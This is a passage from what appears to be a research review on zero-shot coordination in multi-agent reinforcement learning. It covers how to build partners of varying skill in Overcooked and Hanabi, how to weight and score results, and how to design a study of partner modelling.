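One way to get a weaker partner is to stop its training early. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used this idea in a training method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents in self-play in the Overcooked kitchens, each from a different random seed, and kept three of the copies saved during each agent's training: the untrained network, the copy whose reward was closest to half the final reward, and the fully trained agent.

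They then froze these 96 partners and trained one new agent with partners chosen from them at random. Because the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adjust to them. The partners had different conventions because they came from different seeds, and different levels of skill because they came from different stages of training. The weaker partners required no extra training, since every agent passes through those stages anyway.

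To find out how much the weaker partners contributed, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 finished partners. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game across five kitchens.

| Test partner | Trained with all three stages | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| A program that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents at all three stages | 11.2 | 6.9 |
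| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

More conventions could not easily make up for a lack of less skilled partners. When Strouse and colleagues trained a new agent with only four self-play agents, each at three stages of training (twelve partners in all), it still delivered 8.4 soups with an agent that imitated a person. Training with 32 fully trained partners led to only 4.7 soups, or 7.0 when those partners had different network designs.

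The partner in the bottom row of the table is untrained and acts more or less at random, so an agent that delivers 8.6 soups with it must be doing most of the work itself. Training with very weak partners may teach an agent to manage without help, which raises its score without making it a better judge of its partner.

In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent trained in a population, or an agent trained with a model that imitates people. Removing partners saved at earlier stages of their training again lowered the score. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents used one much more than the other. These results made the method a standard baseline, though several newer methods now report higher scores.

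An agent saved partway through training can differ from the finished agent in more than skill. A pair of half-trained cooks could earn half of the final reward by doing every job slowly, or by filling pots well but rarely delivering the soup. Strouse and colleagues gave a small reward for each tomato placed in a pot, so early versions may well have learned to fetch tomatoes before they learned to serve soup. A half-trained agent also may not have settled on its final conventions. Researchers who compare half-trained partners with finished ones could therefore be varying skill, division of labour and convention at once.

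### Random actions

A simpler method takes a good policy and replaces some of its actions with random ones. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, build on a 2023 training method of this kind called E3T, which makes each partner from the current ego agent:

π_p = ε π_r + (1 − ε) π_ego

Here π_r chooses every action at random, and ε is the share of the partner's actions that π_r chooses. The partner is a copy of the ego agent at ε = 0 and entirely random at ε = 1.

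An invented example shows what a small ε does over many steps. A cook has to walk ten squares along a narrow corridor. At each step he can move in one of four directions, use whatever is in front of him, or stand still, so a random choice is correct one time in six.

| ε | Chance of the right action | Chance of ten steps without a mistake | Average steps to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 65% | 10.5 |
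| 0.1 | 92% | 42% | 11.1 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 6% | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 25% | about one in a million | 100 |

At ε = 0.1, the cook makes at least one mistake on most trips but arrives only about one step late on average, because random steps forwards and backwards cancel out and he can always resume walking. If a single mistake ruined the job, he would fail 58% of the time. The same ε can describe a nearly perfect partner when mistakes can be repaired and a bad one when they can't, so it is a poor way to compare skill across games.

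A partner made by E3T follows the ego agent's own conventions whenever it isn't acting at random. This is useful in tests because researchers can lower a partner's skill while largely preserving its convention. But it is a weakness in training, since the ego agent never meets a partner that consistently follows a different convention.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents start at the centre of a small grid and score most when each reaches a different one of four goals. E3T agents averaged 990 points with copies of themselves but only 131 with agents from other E3T training runs. Practising with clumsy partners had not taught them what to do when a capable partner headed for the same goal.

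The choice of ε can also give a method an unfair advantage if it is tuned to the test partner, because an agent wouldn't have that help with a stranger. Ruhdorfer and colleagues point out that E3T used a different value depending on the kitchen and the partner.

### Slower, noisier and more short-sighted partners

Researchers can also make a partner wait between actions without changing how it chooses them, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did. A slowed cook's aims are still easy to infer, because it walks straight to the onions, but its plan may no longer suit its speed. If it learned to cross the kitchen for a plate when it was quick, it will keep doing so once slowed, even though it would now do better to stay by the pot. Its score then falls because of both its lower speed and its unsuitable plan. Training the cook at the slower speed would remove this problem, but it might learn a different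 division of labour.

Lowering the softmax parameter β makes a partner less consistent, as random actions do, but the partner still makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Suppose its three possible actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 points. At β = 1, it picks the best action 73% of the time and the second-best almost all of the rest, for an average of 9.7 points. A partner that also picks the best action 73% of the time, but divides its mistakes evenly between the other two, averages only 8.5. The two would look equally skilled if measured by how often they pick the best action, although the second loses more than five times as many points through its mistakes.

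Softmax can also erase conventions. A deterministic partner that values left and right equally may always break the tie by going left, which is a convention the ego agent can learn. A softmax partner with the same values will choose each direction half of the time at any finite β, however high, so replacing the deterministic partner with it removes the convention.

A partner that searches fewer steps ahead makes more systematic mistakes. In Overcooked, a planner that counts only delivery points and looks 20 steps ahead assigns no value to filling an empty pot, because the soup takes that long to cook. A somewhat longer horizon would include the delivery, so skill may jump at one search depth rather than rise smoothly. Researchers could soften the jump by also giving the planner credit for intermediate tasks. The short-sighted planner's mistakes would also occur in the same situations every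 time, so an ego agent could learn to anticipate them.

### Partners who lack particular abilities

A partner can be excellent at some jobs and unable to do others. In the simulated household that Tisnikar and colleagues built, the partner's list of abilities has 20 yes-or-no entries for picking up, putting down and washing objects in each of five rooms, and for moving between the rooms. The robot can do everything, but it has to infer its partner's list from the tasks they complete together.

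After each task, the robot draws 500 possible lists of its partner's abilities. It works out how the team would have done the task if each list were correct, and keeps the lists that give a result close enough to what happened. If 30 of the 40 lists it kept included the ability to wash dishes in the kitchen, for example, the robot would put the chance that its partner has that ability at 75%. It then plans the next task as if its partner has every ability rated above 50%. Evidence from earlier tasks carries over because the partner's abilities stay the same when the goal changes.

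Tisnikar and colleagues tested the robot with two simulated people. The less capable one could go anywhere but could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The more capable one could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and living room. Each could overrule the robot when its next action conflicted with the person's plan. At the start, they overruled about 75% of the robot's actions. After several tasks, the rate fell below 30% with the more capable person and below 5% with the less capable one.

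The robot therefore coordinated better with the weaker partner, probably because each missing ability rules out some ways of sharing the work and leaves the robot fewer plans to choose between. In contrast, when researchers weaken a partner by adding random errors, the partner becomes harder to predict. Some of the remaining corrections with the more capable person concerned only the order of the work. Most jobs had the same agent in both plans but were done at different times.

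The results in Overcooked were less clear. The list had ten entries, and Tisnikar and colleagues tried three partners: one who couldn't handle vegetables, one who couldn't cut or deliver, and one who couldn't handle plates or deliver. After five tasks, the robot still had about a fifth of the entries wrong. It gave its partners fewer jobs they couldn't do than a robot that assumed they could do everything, but corrections hardly fell with the first two partners and only modestly with the third. Many ways of making a soup earn similar scores, so knowing what a partner can do often isn't enough to predict which way the partner will choose.

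People's abilities were harder still to infer. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 participants and created the same three sets of missing abilities by blocking some of their commands. The original method often rejected every candidate list because people didn't follow the planner's route. A revised version worked out up to 50 ways to complete the task for each list and kept the list if any resembled the recording. This lowered the share of wrong entries from 49% to 29%, 75% to 39% and 46% to 27% for the three sets.

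The revised method has a much lower error rate than the original, but a robot could do about as well by assuming that its partner can do everything. If each restriction removes only the abilities it names, the partner who can't handle vegetables and the one who can't handle plates or deliver each lack three of the ten abilities. For these two partners, that assumption would get 30% of the entries wrong. The revised method may have identified the more important gaps, but the error rates don't show whether it did.

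In all these simulations, the partner knew its own limits and planned around them, so it was a capable agent with fewer options rather than a clumsy one. Removing abilities also changes who does what, so a lower team score could reflect lost skill, a less efficient division of labour, or both.

### Imitating people

The most direct way to make a partner with human weaknesses is to train a program on recorded human play. Researchers can do this at several skill levels in chess, as with Maia, because websites hold huge numbers of games by players with known ratings. There is no comparable record for the cooking game Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues had five games per kitchen, and used half of that data to build their imitation of a person and the other half to build a second imitation for training. Such a program reproduces an average of the people who took part, and researchers can't adjust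 its skill.

Choosing players by rating doesn't control for their style, as the chess experiments showed. An agent that imitates their recorded play also adds mistakes of its own. In a situation missing from the recordings, it may get stuck where a person of the same level would walk away. More recordings would make such situations rarer.

### Partners made during training

Recent methods create partners while the ego agent is learning, instead of using a fixed pool. In Kang and colleagues' State-Blocked Coordination, a partner loses points for coming close to a chosen situation, such as standing on a particular square, so it has to find another way to do the job. One network can play many such partners because it receives the penalised situation as an input. The ego agent doesn't see the penalties and earns the normal reward. It plays about half of its games with copies of itself and half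 with these partners.

The choice of penalty matters because a cook who avoids the plates can't serve soup, while one who avoids a square of a corridor only takes a detour. The program estimates each penalty's loss, meaning how much it lowers the expected score. Early in training, the program chooses among penalties almost evenly. By the end, it chooses each one with a probability proportional to e^(−loss), so a penalty whose loss is three points greater than another's is about 20 times less likely to be chosen.

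The table shows how well agents scored with partners from other training runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | E3T | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 38 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 98 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 165 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 105 | 160 |

In the game with four goals, State-Blocked Coordination averaged 957 points with separately trained partners, while Fictitious Co-Play averaged 236. State-Blocked Coordination also scored highest in all five kitchens in a study with 40 people, who collided with it less often per soup delivered.

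The comparison may favor the newer method. Kang and colleagues trained the Fictitious Co-Play agents for 30 million steps, whereas Strouse and colleagues used a billion, though Strouse's agents learned from images, which usually takes longer. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method's settings for each environment.

This success probably does not come from varying skill. As training proceeds, the program increasingly selects penalties that do little harm to partners' performance at the task. In the game with four goals, for example, a partner who avoids one goal can head for another that is just as good. The method seems mainly to produce partners with different routes and conventions, and any loss of skill is a side effect. Such partners are also not enough by themselves. In Counter Circuit, an agent that never trained with copies of itself scored only 69.

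Ruhdorfer and colleagues vary skill more directly in Unsupervised Partner Design. They draw a different ε between 0 and 1 for each new partner and bias some partners' random actions, so that one might often stand still while another keeps stepping left. The ego agent plays several games with each candidate, then trains with those whose scores varied most. If the scores hardly vary, the agent either always fails with that partner or has already learned to work with it.

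One comparison of training methods paired agents with scripted cooks, planners modelled on people, and agents trained to work well with their own partners but badly with others. Unsupervised Partner Design, the new method, averaged 94 points over the five kitchens, E3T 77 and Fictitious Co-Play 45. Fictitious Co-Play did slightly better than Unsupervised Partner Design in one kitchen, Forced Coordination. It had beaten E3T in all four kitchens in Kang and colleagues' comparison, where every agent met partners trained by its own method. The ranking of training methods therefore depends heavily on the test partners.

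Choosing partners by how much their scores varied contributed little. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained with random candidates instead, the average fell only from 94 to 90, and most of that drop came from one kitchen. Removing the biased actions lowered the average to 86. Selecting by variation may have helped little because scores can vary for reasons the ego agent can't control. A partner that randomly ruins half of the games would look ideal for training, even if the ego agent had nothing left to learn about working with it.

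Because these partners mix the current ego agent with random play, their skill also changes as the agent improves. A partner with ε = 0.3 is much weaker early in training than late. Another laboratory could repeat the procedure but would not get the same partners, so a test still needs a fixed set of partners. The conference version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* also reports strong results in Level-Based Foraging, another cooperative game. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses regret, the shortfall from the best response, to guide similar open-ended training, and reports significantly better results than its baselines with unseen teammates in both games.

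### Reading partners or seeing more of the kitchen

Weak partners may improve training by putting the ego agent in situations that two skilled cooks would rarely produce, such as plates left on odd counters or a cook stopped in a doorway. An ego agent that has practised in those situations can handle them later, whoever caused them, even if it hasn't learned to interpret its partner's behaviour.

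Gessler and colleagues illustrate the point with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, so Bob can always work out from the bulb which animal she saw. Bobs trained in self-play saw only the bulbs their own Alices used, and they failed with other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every Alice because he had seen all the bulbs, not because he had learned to tell one Alice from another.

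The same explanation fits their results in the standard Overcooked kitchens. The varied starting situations that raised scores in Counter Circuit also helped in two other kitchens. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions. In Forced Coordination, the average score with separately trained partners rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents scored when paired with themselves. In Coordination Ring, it rose from 96 to 198. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures with strangers in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

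This evidence weakens the usual interpretation of Fictitious Co-Play. Strouse and colleagues themselves noticed that people stand still for much of the game. Self-play agents rarely see this in training, but an agent trained with beginners does. The large gain from adding half-trained and untrained partners may therefore come mostly from practice with cooks who stand still and with badly placed tomatoes.

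Even after the extra practice, agents in Coordination Ring scored 71 points less with strangers than with themselves, and agents in Counter Circuit scored 44 points less. Conflicting conventions could explain these gaps, but so could situations the agents had still not met, particularly in Counter Circuit, which is larger than the other kitchens.

OvercookedV2, the new version by Gessler and colleagues, provides a stronger reply. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and the recipe changes. In the "button" kitchens, the cook who can see the recipe can show it to the other for a small penalty. In the "feedback" kitchens, the cooks must learn from whether a delivery was correct, and in the "demonstration" kitchens, they must infer the recipe from what a partner puts in the pot. Wrong deliveries can lose points. The last three columns give average scores with separately trained partners.

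| Kitchen | Varied starts, with itself | Ordinary self-play | Varied starts | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button, simple | 156 | −55 | −17 | 46 |
| Button, ring | 165 | −12 | −16 | 6 |
| Feedback, simple | 161 | −81 | −55 | 6 |
| Feedback, wide | 137 | −30 | −12 | 23 |
| Demonstration, simple | 170 | 36 | 112 | 1 |
| Demonstration, wide | 192 | 40 | 60 | 13 |

Training agents from varied starting situations helped a lot in the simple demonstration kitchen. Elsewhere, agents trained this way scored well with copies of themselves but badly with unfamiliar partners, often below zero. Those partners sent signals the agents didn't understand, and the agents couldn't learn what the signals meant by seeing more of the kitchen.

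This shows that some tasks require more than practice in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that weak partners teach the missing skill. Fictitious Co-Play scored above zero in every kitchen, but averages of 1 and 6 are little better than the score of about zero that a pair would get for never delivering anything. Only its average of 46 in the simple button kitchen looks like much success. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of partners and suggest that a larger one might have helped.

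Kang and colleagues' experiments in Counter Circuit also suggest that training with varied partners matters more than predicting what a partner will do. Their ego agent included a component that predicted the partner's next action. Without that component, its score with separately trained partners fell from 168 to 142, a difference smaller than the typical variation between training runs. When they kept the component but removed the partners with penalties, the score fell to 38, close to the 32 of ordinary self-play.

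Researchers could test the objection directly by saving the situations that weak partners create and starting self-play from them. If an agent trained this way did as well as one trained with the weak partners, it would not have needed to learn anything about partners. Strouse and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Researchers can also check whether an agent uses information about its partner by replacing the partner during a game, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did.

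The table summarises what each method varies and the most likely source of confusion when researchers use it to study skill.

| Method | What researchers vary | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Saved stages of training | How long the partner has learned | Early versions may lack whole jobs or settled conventions |
| Random actions | The share of actions chosen at random | The partner is less predictable, and the cost of errors depends on the task |
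| Slower action | The wait between actions | The partner's plan may suit a faster agent |
| Lower softmax parameter | How strongly value guides each choice | Ties become random, which can erase conventions |
| Shallower search | How far ahead the partner plans | Skill may jump suddenly at one depth |
| Missing abilities | Which actions the partner can carry out | The division of labour changes too |
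| Imitation of rated players | The level of the players imitated | Style changes with level, and imitation adds errors |
| State-Blocked Coordination | Which situations the partner avoids | Routes and conventions may change more than skill |
| Unsupervised Partner Design | The amount and bias of random actions | Partners change as the ego agent learns |

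## Choosing the skill range and scoring the results

A researcher who can make partners at any skill level still has to choose which levels to include and how to compare scores earned with weak partners to scores earned with strong ones. Either choice can change which ego agent ranks highest.

### A minimum standard for teams

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, set the lower limit with a rule about competence. They challenged other researchers to build agents that could join unfamiliar teammates, and proposed a way to compare two candidates. The researcher first collects a pool of possible teammates and chooses s_min, the lowest average score that counts as doing the task. An agent in the pool is competent if, for each task, it belongs to some team from the pool that averages at least s_min. The comparison then repeats five steps:

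1. Pick a task at random.
2. From the pool, pick at random a team of two or more that averages at least s_min on that task.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, run the task, and add the score to that candidate's total.
5. Do the same with the second candidate and the same remaining teammates.

The candidate with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool and those tasks. Both candidates may know what the pool contains, but not which teammates they will meet. The pool can be infinite if the researcher defines it by a limit, such as a top speed of two metres a second.

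Because the minimum applies to teams, a very weak agent can qualify by working with a strong one. Suppose s_min is 50 points in a kitchen where an expert scores 60 alone. A cook who stands idle counts as competent, since he and the expert score 60 together. If step 3 removes the expert, the candidate has to work with the idle cook. Stone and colleagues note that a single agent can reach s_min in some tasks, such as foraging, while others, such as pushing heavy boxes, need a team. If a box takes two agents to push, any pair that includes an idle agent fails, so he doesn't qualify. In the kitchen, the researcher would have to set s_min above 60 to exclude him.

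The rule can also exclude excellent agents, because the minimum measures compatibility as well as skill. For example, a pool might contain one copy each of several Hanabi agents that average 24 points with copies of themselves but about 2 with one another. No pair would reach a minimum of 15, so none of the agents would count as competent under this definition, but adding a second copy of each would admit them all.

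The choice of s_min also affects how often the candidate meets each partner. In a two-player task, suppose a strong cook reaches s_min with either a middling or a weak cook, but the middling and weak cooks don't reach it together. The candidate then meets the strong cook half of the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the researcher raises s_min until only the strong and middling cooks qualify together, the candidate no longer meets the weak cook and meets the other two equally often.

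The totals do not separate teamwork from the candidate's own ability. Stone and colleagues suggested trying the idea at RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, with teams of robots of varying strength whose programmers had not coordinated. In these games, a fast robot that ignores its teammates could easily outscore a slow one that fits in with them. Comparing two versions of the same robot, with and without a partner model, would avoid this problem.

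### What a pool of Hanabi partners tests

*Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) recommends no ideal range of skill, because different ranges test different abilities. An earlier pool of Hanabi partners mixed simple rule-based players with one that acted at random and one that played risky cards and gave random hints. An agent does better in a pool like that if it can spot bad partners and guard against them. In a pool of experts with elaborate conventions, the agent has to work out which convention its partner is using.

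Scores from a 2018 competition suggest that a mixed pool can also shrink the differences between agents. Canaan and colleagues, who finished second, report that the winning program averaged 20.57 points with copies of itself, while their own entry averaged 17.52, a gap of about three points. With a pool similar to the mixed one, the scores were 13.28 and 12.85, a gap of less than half a point.

The winner modelled its partners, using Bayes' rule to track which of several sample players the current partner most resembled. The second pair of scores is not enough to conclude that this hardly helped, because the two programs differed in many other ways and some partners may have played too badly for any program to score well with them. An average over the whole pool cannot show whether the winner did better with the partners worth modelling.

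If competitors know the partners in a pool in advance, they can tune their agents to them, but if the organisers keep the partners secret, nobody else can repeat the test. Canaan and colleagues propose publishing a program that generates a fresh pool each time. Their program classifies Hanabi players by two habits: how likely a card is to be playable when the player chooses to play it, based only on the literal content of the hints, and how often the player gives a hint when it can. They divide each habit into 20 ranges, which gives 400 combinations, and the program looks for the best player in each.

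The resulting pool should be varied but unlike any real group of players. The program searches for both the best player who never gives hints and the best player who gives them sensibly. If both enter the pool, a plain average gives them equal weight.

### Rankings that change with the partners

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, tested Overcooked agents with partners at two skill levels. Their method, COLE, trains a series of agents, and each new agent practises with earlier ones that the others cooperate poorly with. In one version, the new agent also spends a quarter of its practice with copies of itself. The middle-level partner was a program that imitates people. The expert partners were the best agents from four rival methods and from COLE itself.

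With the middle-level partner, COLE scored higher than its rivals in all five kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, the version without self-play did better than the version with it. With experts, the version without self-play did worse in four of the five kitchens, and in Forced Coordination it scored below all four rival methods. In one recorded game, this agent blocked an expert for about 11 seconds after the expert had picked up a plate to serve the soup. Practice with awkward partners may have taught it to take over jobs but not to leave them to a competent partner.

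Replacing one expert also changed the ranking of the rival methods. Li and colleagues tested each version of COLE in a separate group of five experts, with the same four rivals in both groups. The table gives each agent's average score with the rest of its group.

| Training method | Forced Coordination, group with COLE without self-play | Forced Coordination, group with COLE with self-play | Counter Circuit, group with COLE without self-play | Counter Circuit, group with COLE with self-play |
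|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 58 | 62 | 44 | 66 |
| Population-based training | 61 | 70 | 48 | 64 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 51 | 62 | 60 | 47 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 79 | 38 | 21 | 77 |
| COLE | 46 | 86 | 91 | 106 |

Maximum Entropy Population, which rewards its training partners for behaving in varied ways, went from first to last in Forced Coordination and from last to second in Counter Circuit. The published averages don't include margins of error, so chance may explain part of these changes. Even so, in a group of five, one partner can strongly affect everyone else's average.

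### Choosing partners by the response they need

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) creates test partners separately from the methods it tests. It first trains many candidate partners, each with its own extra rewards for particular game events. Every candidate also earns the normal score, which discourages sabotage. Each one learns alongside a teammate that earns only the normal score, and this teammate becomes an estimate of the best response to that candidate.

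They then look for a group of candidates whose best responses differ. For each best response, they list how often various events occur in its games. They measure the similarity of two lists by their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The diversity of a group is the determinant of the table of similarities. To get the determinant for two lists, multiply the two lists' similarities with themselves, then subtract the square of their similarity with each other.

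In an invented example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have nothing in common, so their diversity is 1. The diversity of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and that of two identical lists is 0. Two partners can therefore behave very differently and still add no diversity if they require the same response, which makes the measure suitable for a study of modelling.

To vary skill, Wang and colleagues add an earlier saved copy of each chosen partner, picked so that its best response earns about half as much with it. This grades a partner by what a good teammate can achieve with it rather than by how it does with a copy of itself. These measures can differ considerably. Canaan and colleagues imagine a Hanabi player who gives no hints until somebody else does. Two such players would do terribly together, though either might be a good partner for someone who hints first.

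To check their pool, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their scores with people and compared that ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. A correlation of 1 between two rankings means the order is the same.

| Test partners | Correlation with people's ranking, Coordination Ring | Correlation with people's ranking, Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's pool | 0.9 | 1.0 |
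| Programs that imitate people | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Self-play agents | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first with self-play partners but fourth with people. The correlation is as high as 0.1 only because ordinary self-play came last in every ranking. Over the other four methods, it is −0.8. With only two kitchens and five methods, one or two swaps in the order can change the correlations a lot, but the results still give a reason to doubt that skilled partners from self-play can stand in for people.

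Wang and colleagues also divided their partners into a moderate half and an expert half. Every method they tested fell further short of the best achievable score with the experts than with the moderate partners, and training with more partners helped less with the experts. They suspect that the methods produce too few kinds of expert to practise with. Another possible reason is that the best response to a weak partner is often to do most of the work, which many agents can manage without knowing much about that partner.

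### How much each partner should count

A plain average of scores depends on how many partners of each kind are in the pool. If an ego agent earns 90 points with one kind of partner and 30 with another, its average is 60 when the pool has one of each. Adding two near-copies of the easier partner raises the average to 75, though the agent has not changed.

One remedy is to group similar partners and give each group the same weight. *ConventionPlay* does this in training by sorting partners into conventions based on how well they score with one another, picking a convention at random, and then picking a partner who follows it. In a matching game with four equally valuable conventions, self-play found some conventions far more often than others. Giving all four equal weight in training raised the test score by up to 40%.

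However, the test also gave the four conventions equal weight, so the agent had trained for the mix it would meet. If most real partners followed the most common convention, training with equal weights could lower the average score. The best weights match how often the ego agent will meet each kind of partner after the study. If nobody knows those frequencies, researchers can report results for each group separately and let readers apply their own weights.

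### Comparing a score with what the partner allows

A team's score also reflects the partner's limits. *ConventionPlay* corrects for them with **coordination efficiency**:

η(π, π′) = J(π, π′) / J*(π′)

As before, J(π, π′) is the pair's average score and J*(π′) is the best possible score with that partner. Suppose an ego agent earns 45 of a possible 50 points with a weak partner and 80 of a possible 100 with a strong one. Its efficiency, J(π, π′)/J*(π′), is 90% with the weak partner and 80% with the strong one. The agent comes closer to the best possible score with the weak partner, even though it earns more points with the strong one.

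The choice of measure can also determine which of two agents ranks higher. If a second agent earns 35 with the weak partner and 92 with the strong one, its average score is higher than the first agent's (63.5 against 62.5), but its average efficiency is lower (81% against 85%). The strong partner allows more points and so counts for more in the average score, while efficiency gives both partners equal weight.

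ZSC-Eval had already used essentially the same ratio, under the name Best Response Proximity. Wang and colleagues summarise it with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This makes the mean less sensitive to a few odd results, but it can hide complete failures. An agent that reaches 80% with six partners and 0% with two gets 80% overall, the same as one that reaches 80% with all eight. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, but that would not reveal the two failures either. To show how an agent copes with difficult partners, researchers need to report its results with each partner.

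*ConventionPlay* tested the measure with partners who differed in the conventions they could follow, not in general skill. Some partners stuck to one convention, while others could adapt to several but not all. Some conventions were worth more than others, so the ego agent had to find the best one its partner knew. In the simplest game, two players tried to choose the same one of eight actions in each of twenty rounds.

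The new method trained its agents with both kinds of partner. When a partner stuck to the least valuable action, these agents tried to lead it to a better one for three to six rounds before giving in, while most other agents gave in after one to three. In the version of the game where every action had a different value, one form of the method reached 81% efficiency with adaptable partners, compared with 39% for Fictitious Co-Play. With partners that could not adapt, it reached 86%, compared with 95% for Fictitious Co-Play.

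That last gap almost disappears when measured in points. With the partners who could not adapt, the two methods averaged 36.6 and 37.4 on a scale where the game's maximum is 100. The two measures probably differ because the new agent wastes most of its rounds on partners who know only a poor convention. Those rounds were worth few points, but those points were a large share of the total possible with those partners.

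The two measures also ranked the methods differently with scripted partners in the same game. Each partner repeated one action until the ego agent tried a different action that the partner knew, then switched to that action. A second form of the new method had the highest average score of nine agents but the fifth-highest efficiency. Fictitious Co-Play was fifth by score and second by efficiency. The results varied a lot between training runs, so part of the reversal could be due to chance.

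### When the best score is an estimate

In most games, nobody knows the best possible score with a given partner, so *ConventionPlay* estimates it. For a partner with one convention, it uses the score that two copies of that partner get together. For an adaptable partner, it uses the best score that partner gets with any known policy from the conventions it can follow. These estimates are reasonable when the partners are already good at their conventions.

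Self-play scores would be a poor baseline for a half-trained cook. Suppose two copies of the cook earn 20 points together, but a skilled teammate could earn 60 with it. An ego agent that earns 40 with the cook would get an efficiency of 200%, when the true figure is 67%. In a study that varies skill, researchers should therefore train a best response to each partner, as Wang and colleagues do.

A trained best response can also score below the true maximum, which makes the efficiency look too high. If researchers estimate that the strong partner in the earlier example allows only 85 points instead of 100, the ego agent's 80 points count as 94% instead of 80%, and it wrongly appears to do better with the strong partner than with the weak one, where its efficiency is 90%. Researchers can train several best responses for each partner, use the strongest, and report how much their scores vary.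 Efficiency is also unsuitable for games where penalties can push scores below zero.

High efficiency does not show that the ego agent used a partner model. If the best policy is to work alone, an agent can reach 100% while ignoring its partner. A measure of what adaptation adds would start from the best single fixed policy:

(score − score of the fixed policy) / (best achievable score − score of the fixed policy)

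Suppose the fixed policy earns 40 points with both the weak and the strong partner. The ego agent earns 45 points with the weak partner, which closes half of the ten-point gap between the fixed policy and the best possible score. It earns 80 points with the strong partner, which closes two thirds of a 60-point gap. By this measure, the agent adapts better to the strong partner, although its efficiency is higher with the weak one. If the fixed policy is already the best response, the gap in the denominator is zero and modeling the partner cannot raise the score.

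### A design with three factors

To test whether near-optimal play hides the benefit of modelling, a study needs to vary the ego agent's skill, the partner's skill, and whether the ego agent models its partner. Two levels of ego skill are enough to start with. Partner skill needs at least three, because the benefit may peak at a middle level, which two levels could not show. With three partner levels and modelling switched on or off, there are twelve combinations, or cells.

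The researcher can set each partner level by the score of a best response trained with those partners, for example 50%, 75% and 100% of the score a best response gets with the strongest partners. She should also measure the ego agent's score with a partner who does nothing, to see how much the weakest partners contribute. Each level should include several separately trained partners and, as far as possible, the same mix of conventions. Switching off the ego agent's modelling should leave everything else unchanged, including its ability to react to an empty pot.

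Before testing any modelling agent, she needs to check that the best response changes within the range. She can do this by training one agent for each of the two levels in this invented example, then testing each agent at both levels.

| Agent trained for | Score with weak partners | Score with strong partners |
|---|---|---|
| Weak partners | 50 | 70 |
| Strong partners | 35 | 100 |

If both levels are equally common, using the right agent for each gives an average of 75, while the better single agent averages 67.5. Knowing the partner's level therefore raises the average by at most 7.5 points, and by less if a compromise policy beats both single agents. If the agent trained for strong partners also earned 50 with weak ones, knowing the level would add nothing, and the researcher would have to widen the range or change the task. She should use different partners for this check and for the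 final test, because a gap that is large by luck with the first group may be smaller with the second.

She should then write down the levels, the weights and the measure of success before she sees any results from the modelling agents. Otherwise, she could keep adding or dropping partners until modelling appeared to help, or appeared not to. The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. If modelling adds 5 points where the best possible score is 50, and 10 points where it is 100, the benefit doubles in points but is the same in efficiency, at 10% of the best possible score.

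The results should include the score in every cell and the estimated best score for each partner. The next table shows a possible pattern in the points that modelling adds.

| Ego agent | Weak partners | Middling partners | Near-optimal partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Near-optimal | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The average gain from modelling is 3.7 points, but individual gains range from 0 to 9. A study with only near-optimal agents would find a gain of 1 point and might dismiss it as noise. To test whether the partner's skill matters, the researcher compares the gains directly. The gain is higher with a middling partner than with a near-optimal one, by 5 points for the competent ego agent and 4 for the near-optimal ego agent. This is called an interaction, because the effect of modelling depends on the partner's skill.

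To show that a gain depends on partner skill, a researcher needs to test the difference between the gain with middling partners and the gain with near-optimal partners. Even if only the first gain is statistically significant, the two may be too close to tell apart. If scores vary equally in every condition, measuring this difference as precisely as the average of the two gains takes four times as many games. The researcher also needs several training runs of each ego agent and several partners at each skill level, because thousands of games between the same two agents are weak evidence of how another pair would do.

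## Telling lack of skill from failure to cooperate in language-model agents

A low team score can mean that the agents couldn't do the work, or that they could do it but failed to help one another. This difference matters when researchers choose how skilled their agents should be, because more skilled agents would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. The two are hard to tell apart in a shared-kitchen task, where making a soup often takes both cooking and coordination. Language-model agents make this easier because researchers can take over one part of an agent's job, such as answering messages, and leave the rest to the model.

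### Automating half of an exchange

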